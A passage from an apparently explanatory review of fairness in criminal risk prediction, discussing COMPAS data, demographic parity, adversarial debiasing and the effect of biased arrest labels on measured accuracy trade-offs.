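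- equal numbers of Black and white cases among both recidivists and non-recidivists.

They repeated each deletion 30 times. The last version produced the largest disparities, even though it equalizes both group size and base rate. Li and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. One possibility is that matching the white base rate to the Black one raised the share of recidivists among these cases from about 42% to 46%. A model trained on more recidivists gives everyone higher scores, which moves more people past the cut-off and can widen the gap. If so, the overall share of positive labels matters as well as the balance between groups.

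The type of crime mattered more, with most of the disparity between Black and white defendants coming from criminal traffic cases, such as driving drunk or with a suspended licence. Among felonies and misdemeanours, the disparities were small and often ran in the opposite direction. The parity gap for a whole court system can therefore depend heavily on how many traffic cases it includes.

When Li and colleagues trained separate logistic regressions for Black and white defendants, the parity gap rose from 3 points to 16, while accuracy changed by less than two points in either group. Increasing the training data from 1,000 cases to 500,000 made little difference to fairness. The difference in false positive rates did vary by period, falling from 8 points in the earliest data to less than 2 in the latest.

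### From resampled records to real courts

Experiments like these are good evidence of what happens when a developer changes only the training data, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if the courts changed. Li and colleagues equalized base rates by deleting records of Black recidivists at random. In a real county, the rates might converge because the police stopped arresting people for driving with suspended licences. The cases that disappeared would then be mostly traffic cases, and a model trained on the rest might behave quite differently.

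Resampling can also hide a disparity. Narla cites work by Sariola and colleagues (2026), who equalized the base rates in hiring data and seemed to achieve parity by the usual measures. But a disparity of about 10% remained when they measured it with data from an audit study.

A larger dataset doesn't correct faulty labels. Ash and colleagues warn that convictions are an imperfect record of crime, and that their data omit time spent in jail or prison and offences outside Wisconsin. They generally treat the outcome as unknown when the sentence is longer than 180 days. As a result, the outcome is missing in 13% of Black defendants' cases and 7% of white defendants' cases. Each row is a case, so someone with five convictions can appear five times.

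The Wisconsin data include a violent-recidivism label, which could support a large test of a less common outcome. But the researchers used the language model GPT-4 to sort about 45,000 charge descriptions into violent and non-violent, and had no correct answers to check its labels against. It sometimes classified the same description differently when they asked again. When an outcome is rare, even a low error rate can make many of the positive labels false. If 5% of cases lead to a new violent offence and 1% of the others are wrongly labelled positive, about one in six positive labels is false.

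Finally, simulations omit the effect of a flag on the defendant. A real flag may lead a judge to detain someone, and Cowgill found that longer detention before trial affects whether people reoffend. Measuring the effect of a risk score on a court requires comparing decisions judges made with and without it, and resampled case records do not contain that comparison.

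## Experiments that impose parity on recidivism predictions

In the published two-year file, COMPAS has an error rate of 36% for Black defendants and 33% for white defendants. Their sum, the joint error, is 69 points, far above the 12-point minimum that Zhao and Gordon's theorem sets under exact parity. The theorem gives an even weaker bound for partial reductions in the parity gap. COMPAS's parity gap is 24 points, twice the base-rate gap, so halving the parity gap would leave the minimum joint error at zero. Each further point of reduction would raise the minimum by one point.

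The number of errors parity would add depends on which defendants' predictions change, so the bound does not determine it. If about half of those defendants are later arrested again, changing their predictions barely affects accuracy.

By a rough calculation, imposing parity could raise the joint error only slightly. In the filtered file of 5,278 Black and white defendants, the parity gap is 24.5 points, and 56% of Black defendants with medium scores (5 to 7) had a new arrest within two years. Suppose a court closed the gap by treating a random selection of these defendants as low risk. Of every 100 changes, 56 would turn a correct flag into a miss and 44 would remove a false alarm, a net increase of 12 errors. The court would have to change about a quarter of all predictions for Black defendants, which would add about 3 points to the joint error.

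The same changes might even improve accuracy in the corrected file, which leaves out the 998 extra recidivists that Barenstein found. In that file, only 55% of Black defendants with a score of 5 or more had a new arrest. High scorers reoffend more often than medium scorers, so the rate for medium scorers is probably below 50%.

Even so, under parity the tool would miss more than half of the Black defendants in the filtered file who reoffend, compared with less than 30% before. Accuracy doesn't reflect this change because it counts a missed reoffender and a false alarm as equally bad. A court that cares more about one of these errors than the other needs a different measure.

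### The cost in violent crime

*Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) measures how much imposing parity would increase violent crime. It uses ProPublica's records for 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County, with violent recidivism within two years as the label.

The analysis starts with a court that weighs the crimes it prevents against the harm of detention. If detaining one person does as much harm as *c* violent crimes, the court does best by detaining everyone whose risk of a violent offence exceeds *c*. If *c* is 0.2, for example, it detains everyone whose risk exceeds 20%. At that cut-off, five detentions prevent one violent crime on average. Parity requires separate cut-offs for the two groups, for the reasons given earlier.

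The researchers trained a logistic regression on all the recorded features except race, instead of using the COMPAS scores, and converted its output to probabilities. The new model gave a randomly chosen defendant who violently reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not 75% of the time, slightly more often than COMPAS did (73%). Adding race did not improve the model.

They then compared rules that each detain 30% of defendants, the share who score 5 or more on COMPAS. With one cut-off for everyone, the court would detain 40% of Black and 18% of white defendants, a parity gap of 22 points. The false positive rates would be 32% and 14%. The table shows the estimated effects of three constraints, averaged over 100 random train-test splits.

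| Constraint | Detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means that the court would have released the person under the single cut-off. The third constraint puts defendants into four bands (0, 1–2, 3–4, and 5 or more prior convictions) and equalizes detention rates within each. It causes a smaller loss because it allows any disparity that comes from differences in criminal history. Whether a court should allow such disparities is a moral question, and the answer affects the size of the loss. If every recorded feature counted as a legitimate reason for a disparity, the constraint would cause no loss because it would change no decisions.

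Of 1,000 defendants, the court detains 300 under either the single cut-off or parity. Parity means detaining 30% of each group, so the court would detain about 50 more white defendants and about 50 fewer Black defendants than under the single cut-off. Suppose that 16% of defendants would commit a violent offence if released, and that the single cut-off would detain 60% of them. Then 64 of the 1,000 would reoffend violently after release, and a 9% increase would mean about six more.

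People would disagree about whether to accept six more violent offenders per 1,000 defendants to remove a 22-point gap in detention. The estimate is useful mainly because it makes that choice concrete, but it depends on several assumptions. It holds the detention rate fixed, so for every Black defendant the court releases, it detains a white defendant with a lower risk. A county that detained fewer Black defendants without replacing them would see more crime, but it would not jail anyone new. The calculation also gives every violent crime the same weight and every detention the same weight, although Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that jailing a sole parent probably does more harm than jailing someone without children.

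The sample is another weakness. Its size matches the number of Black and white defendants in ProPublica's ready-made violent file. That file overstates how common violent reoffending was, so the true number of extra offences is probably lower than in the example above.

The paper favours a single cut-off, partly because American courts would probably apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test for racial classifications, to separate cut-offs by race. It also suggests gathering better data, raising the cut-off for everyone, or replacing jail with community supervision so that each error does less harm. None of these changes needs racial cut-offs.

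### Hiding group membership from the model

Separate cut-offs require the court to know each defendant's race when it decides. Other methods use group membership only during training.

Zhao and Gordon tried to impose parity on income predictions from the Adult census data, where the label is an income of at least $50,000 and the base rates are 31% for men and 11% for women. They trained one neural network to predict income and a second, called the adversary, to predict a person's sex from the first network's features. Training penalised the first network when the adversary predicted sex well, which pushed it towards features that were similar for men and women. A higher weight on the adversary strengthens this push.

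| Weight on the adversary | Parity gap | Overall error rate | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 points | 15.7% | 27.5 points |
| 0.1 | 19.0 points | 15.9% | 27.8 points |
| 1 | 11.3 points | 16.2% | 28.6 points |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 16.6% | 29.5 points |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 20.1% | 36.0 points |

Adding an adversary with a weight of 5 cut the gap by almost 16 points, to 3.2, and raised the error rate by less than one point. The next increase in weight cut the gap only to 2.8, a difference that could be due to chance, and raised the error rate by 3.5 points. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would have a gap of zero and an error rate of about 25%, so the final model had lost half of the original model's advantage in accuracy over that baseline.

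The results are consistent with Zhao and Gordon's theorem, as they say, but the theorem explains little of the pattern. As the gap fell from 18.9 to 3.2 points, the lower bound on the joint error rose by almost 16 points, while the joint error itself rose by 2. In the last step, the bound rose by 0.4 points and the joint error by 6.5. The likelier explanation for the last step is that such a strong adversary destroyed information about income as well as sex.

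The error rate also rose proportionally more for women than for men. The joint error and the difference between the groups' error rates imply that women's error rate rose from 8% to 12%, and men's from about 20% to 24%.

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Adult and COMPAS. The COMPAS label was two-year recidivism, and the groups were Black defendants and everyone else. One method aims at demographic parity by hiding the group from an adversary. The others aim at equalized odds by hiding the group only among people with the same outcome. On Adult, all the fair methods reduced the parity gap, and the parity method reduced it most, as expected. On COMPAS, the joint error rose for every fair method as the researchers increased the weight on fairness. Their own method, CFAIR, had the smallest increase there but lost considerable accuracy on Adult.

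Unlike similar methods, CFAIR minimises the balanced error rate, which gives the two labels equal total weight. About 25% of people in the Adult data have a high income, so each of them counts about three times as much as a person without one. A model that minimises this weighted error predicts a high income for anyone whose probability of having one exceeds 25%, instead of 50%. Among people with a probability of 30%, that prediction is wrong 70% of the time. In the COMPAS file, 47% of labels are positive, so the cut-off moves only from 50% to 47% and few predictions change.

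The equal weights do have a purpose. Zhao and colleagues show that for a model with equalized odds,

difference between the groups' error rates = base-rate gap × |false positive rate − false negative rate|

When positive labels are uncommon, ordinary models miss many positives and raise few false alarms. With a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 40%, the groups' error rates on Adult would differ by about 7 points. If the false positive and false negative rates were both 18%, the groups would have the same error rate, but the overall error rate would rise from about 14% to 18%. The experimental results roughly fit this pattern. CFAIR was the only method that brought the groups' error rates close together on Adult, and doing so reduced its accuracy.

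Label imbalance therefore matters in these experiments mainly through how a method weights errors. Besides having more imbalanced labels, Adult has a larger base-rate gap than COMPAS (20 points against 13) and more unequal group sizes. The comparison does not separate these differences, so the Adult results do not show that parity itself reduces predictive performance more when labels are imbalanced.

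### Editing an existing model

An organisation that has already tested a model may not want to replace it. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) proposes COMMOD, a method that changes as few of the old model's predictions as possible and shows which features led to each change. It multiplies the old model's score by a number that depends on the person's features. A negative multiplier reverses the prediction. The training penalises multipliers far from 1 and uses an adversary, a separate model trained to predict the person's group from the new scores.

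The paper measures demographic parity with the parity ratio instead of the gap, and equalized odds with the sum of the differences in true positive and false positive rates. On COMPAS, with race as the group, an ordinary logistic regression had a parity ratio of 0.63 and an accuracy of 65.8%. In a worked example, COMMOD changed 8% of the predictions, which raised the ratio from 0.60 to 0.78 and lowered accuracy from 66% to 62%.

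If 8% of predictions change and accuracy falls by 4 points, about three quarters of the changed predictions had been right. For people near the cut-off, the share would be about half, so these figures imply that the method was not changing borderline cases. COMMOD doesn't use a defendant's race when it makes a prediction, so it has to rely on other features. In this example, it mostly changed predictions for older people. Di Gennaro and colleagues also tested two methods that do use race when making predictions, and these generally gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness. This result agrees with Lipton and colleagues' argument that methods blind to group membership lose a lot of accuracy to achieve parity.

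The paper also gives results for an established adversarial method under many settings. On COMPAS, the middle half of the parity ratios ranged from 0.73 to 0.81, and the middle half of the accuracies ranged from 62.4% to 65.4%. These ranges come from separate rankings, so the runs with the highest ratios were not necessarily the least accurate. Reaching a ratio of about 0.8 on COMPAS therefore seems to lower accuracy by a few points at most. But a few points are a large share of the model's gain over predicting "no" for everyone, which is already right about 55% of the time in the published data.

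When a positive prediction is a burden, changing as few predictions as possible can mean imposing that burden on more people. Di Gennaro and colleagues prove that, for a given number of changes, the ratio rises most if the changes either all add positive predictions in the group with the lower rate or all remove them in the group with the higher rate. In the filtered COMPAS file, a court could raise the ratio from 0.57 to 0.8 by flagging about 270 more white defendants or by removing the flags of about 515 Black defendants. The first option needs fewer changes, but it helps nobody. COMMOD, unlike the theorem, takes accuracy into account, but anyone who uses such a method on risk scores should check whether it added or removed positive predictions.

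### Reducing unfairness or moving it

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, ask whether fairness methods reduce unfairness or only exchange one kind for another. They measure two kinds, both distinct from the parity gap. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' outcome rates among people with the same score. Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome, which is close to a violation of equalized odds. Elzayn and Goldin average each difference over the population, giving more weight to scores and outcomes where both groups are well represented.

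For any score that is calibrated in the population as a whole, they prove that

miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × (group 1's share of positive labels − group 1's share of negative labels)

Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. The right-hand side is called the "total unfairness budget". This budget is zero only if the score is perfect or the base rates are equal, which implies the familiar conflict between calibration and equalized odds.

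The identity also applies to yes-or-no predictions, such as the published COMPAS counts for Black and white defendants. If a flag counts as a score of 0.62 and no flag as a score of 0.32, the shares of people rearrested in each case, the mean squared error is 0.226. Black defendants make up 66.3% of those with a new arrest and 54.7% of those without one, a difference of 0.116, so the budget is 0.226 × 0.116 = 0.026. Miscalibration, which Northpointe's defenders focused on, accounts for 44% of the budget, and imbalance, which its critics focused on, accounts for 56%.

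Demographic parity comes in through a step in the proof, which implies that

difference in average scores = base-rate gap − miscalibration / (group 1's share × group 0's share)

where the last two shares are of the whole population. For COMPAS this is about 12 − 5 = 7 points. To bring the average scores together, miscalibration would have to cancel the entire base-rate gap. It would rise from 0.012 to 0.029, which is more than the whole budget at the current level of accuracy. Imbalance would then have to become slightly negative, meaning that white defendants would have higher scores than Black defendants with the same outcome. By these measures, parity does move unfairness from one place to another. But someone who objects to the parity gap itself would count its removal as a gain, and the budget has no entry for that.

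Elzayn and Goldin tested nine existing fairness methods on COMPAS, including one that imposed demographic parity, with two-year recidivism as the label and Black and white defendants as the groups. Methods that reduced either miscalibration or imbalance tended to increase the other. They also tended to reduce accuracy, which increased the total of miscalibration and imbalance. Elzayn and Goldin then penalised a logistic regression for imbalance among people who reoffended. On COMPAS, strengthening the penalty eventually reversed the direction of the imbalance among people who did not reoffend.

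Results on three other datasets were broadly similar, and the paper concludes that accuracy and fairness are complements, because a more accurate score has a smaller budget. That is true of the two measures in the identity but not of demographic parity, because a perfect predictor has a budget of zero and still has a parity gap as large as the base-rate gap.

The total is also a net figure, so a small total could hide two large disparities, with unfairness to Black defendants at some scores canceling unfairness to white defendants at others. Elzayn and Goldin stress that this is a matter of arithmetic and does not make such offsets acceptable.

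### Differences between training runs

Most of these experiments compare methods on one dataset, where the differences can be only a few points and some may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues' COMPAS test set has 1,852 people, about half of them Black. With selection rates near 50%, the margin of error on a parity gap is about plus or minus 4.6 points. If one method has a gap of 8 points and another has a gap of 5, a different random split could reverse their order.

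The choice of training data adds more variation. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2024), Cooper and colleagues trained many copies of a model on random resamples of the same data and checked how often their predictions agreed for each person. Almost every copy gave the same prediction for some people in COMPAS, but for many others the predictions were so evenly split that a single model's prediction was close to a coin toss. Cooper and colleagues then combined the copies and made no prediction for people whose predictions varied too much across them. On most of the standard datasets they studied, the remaining predictions were close to fair without a fairness method.

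Part of what looks like bias on COMPAS is instability, which is a serious problem for research that reports one model and one gap. A method that seems to reduce bias may only have benefited from chance. But Cooper and colleagues mainly compared error rates between groups, so their result is weaker evidence about demographic parity. Averaging many models removes random variation but not a base-rate gap. If Black defendants have higher estimated risks in every model, the combined model will still flag them more often. A court must also decide what to do with the people for whom the system declines to make a prediction.

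Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also cite work by Black and colleagues on "model multiplicity", the idea that a task almost always has several models with about the same accuracy, some with smaller disparities than others. A developer can therefore train many models and choose one with a smaller gap, with little loss of accuracy. The developer should then measure that model's gap again on new data, because the smallest of many measured gaps is likely to be small partly by luck.

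### Whether biased labels create the cost

All the losses in predictive performance reported so far are measured against the recorded label. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that this makes them misleading. Because arrests are a biased record of crime, a model that predicts arrests less well might predict crimes just as well or better.

They first estimated that Black defendants receive scores 12% to 19% higher than similar people do, then trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data. Non-Black defendants had a high COMPAS score 0.48 times as often as Black defendants, and the model predicted a high score for them only 0.37 times as often. They conclude that standard models amplify the bias in their training data. That may be true, but a cut-off can produce the same effect without any bias. In the earlier example with evenly spread probabilities, the ratio of the base rates was 0.6, but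 a model with exactly correct probabilities had a parity ratio of 0.33.

In the second part, they searched a series of models for one with demographic parity. The fairest had a selection-rate gap near zero, but its accuracy was 31% lower for Black defendants and 5% lower for everyone else. They then used the corrected two-year file to compare the most accurate model with the fairest one. The article's definitions of positive and negative seem to switch here, but its discussion suggests the following reading.

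| Kind of error | Black defendants | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly predicted high risk | 63 → 2 | 27 → 1 |
| Wrongly predicted low risk | 107 → 250 | 124 → 171 |
| All errors | 170 → 252 | 151 → 172 |

Measured against the records, total errors rose substantially, from 321 to 424, or by about a third. Only three people were still wrongly predicted to be high risk, so the model probably reached parity by flagging hardly anyone, as models for rare outcomes do. The claim that the increase in errors is overstated depends on the argument about labels, which the experiment does not test because it has no data on crimes that did not lead to arrest.

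The argument is sound for some kinds of bias. In the earlier example of two equally large groups, the probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100% in group 0 and from 0 to 60% in group 1. Suppose that these are probabilities of *arrest*, that both groups reoffend equally, and that police catch every reoffender in group 0 but only 60% of those in group 1.

| Error measured against | One cut-off | Parity |
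|---|---|---|
| Arrest records | 26.7% | 28.8% |
| Actual reoffending | 30.6% | 26.6% |

Imposing parity lowers accuracy by 2 points when predictions are scored against the arrest records, but raises it by 4 points when they are scored against actual reoffending. The predictions are the same in both rows. The single cut-off misses many reoffenders in group 1 because the records understate their risk, and parity corrects most of this error. A researcher who had only the arrest records would wrongly report a trade-off between parity and accuracy.

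In *Recovering from Biased Data* (2020), Blum and Stangl start with groups that are truly alike, corrupt the training data for one of them, for example by changing some of its positive labels to negative, and then train a model under a fairness constraint. They prove that, under a range of such distortions, requiring equal true positive rates recovers the rule that is best for the uncorrupted data. Their main result concerns this constraint, though they also examine demographic parity. An organisation that cares only about accuracy can therefore have a reason to impose a fairness constraint, if it knows what kind of bias it faces.

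That condition is hard to meet in Broward County. Unequal policing probably inflates the recorded racial gap in general recidivism, which supports Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's argument. Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider the violent recidivism label less open to bias, but it may understate the gap. If arrests miss more Black violent offenders than white ones, parity would increase violent crime by more than the 9% they estimate.

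Mortgage lending is a clearer case of a doubtful label. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe an earlier study by Zou and Khern-am-nuai of US mortgage applications from 2019. Reducing the gap in approval rates between Black applicants and others from 17.4 points to 1.5 raised the number of Black applicants approved from 4,722 to 12,494, but lowered accuracy by about 3 points overall and 15 points for Black applicants. The label was whether the lender had approved the application, not whether the borrower repaid, so a "false positive" was someone whom the model approved and the lender had turned down. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects less agreement with past decisions, which the study found to be biased. It does not show how many of the new borrowers would have defaulted.

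All these experiments change predictions, but judges can respond to a prediction in ways that no dataset records. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a study by Stevenson and Doleac of judges in Virginia, who changed their sentencing when they were given a risk tool and then came to rely on it less. The judges also considered factors other than risk, such as a defendant's youth, so equal selection rates in the scores would not have guaranteed equal rates of imprisonment.
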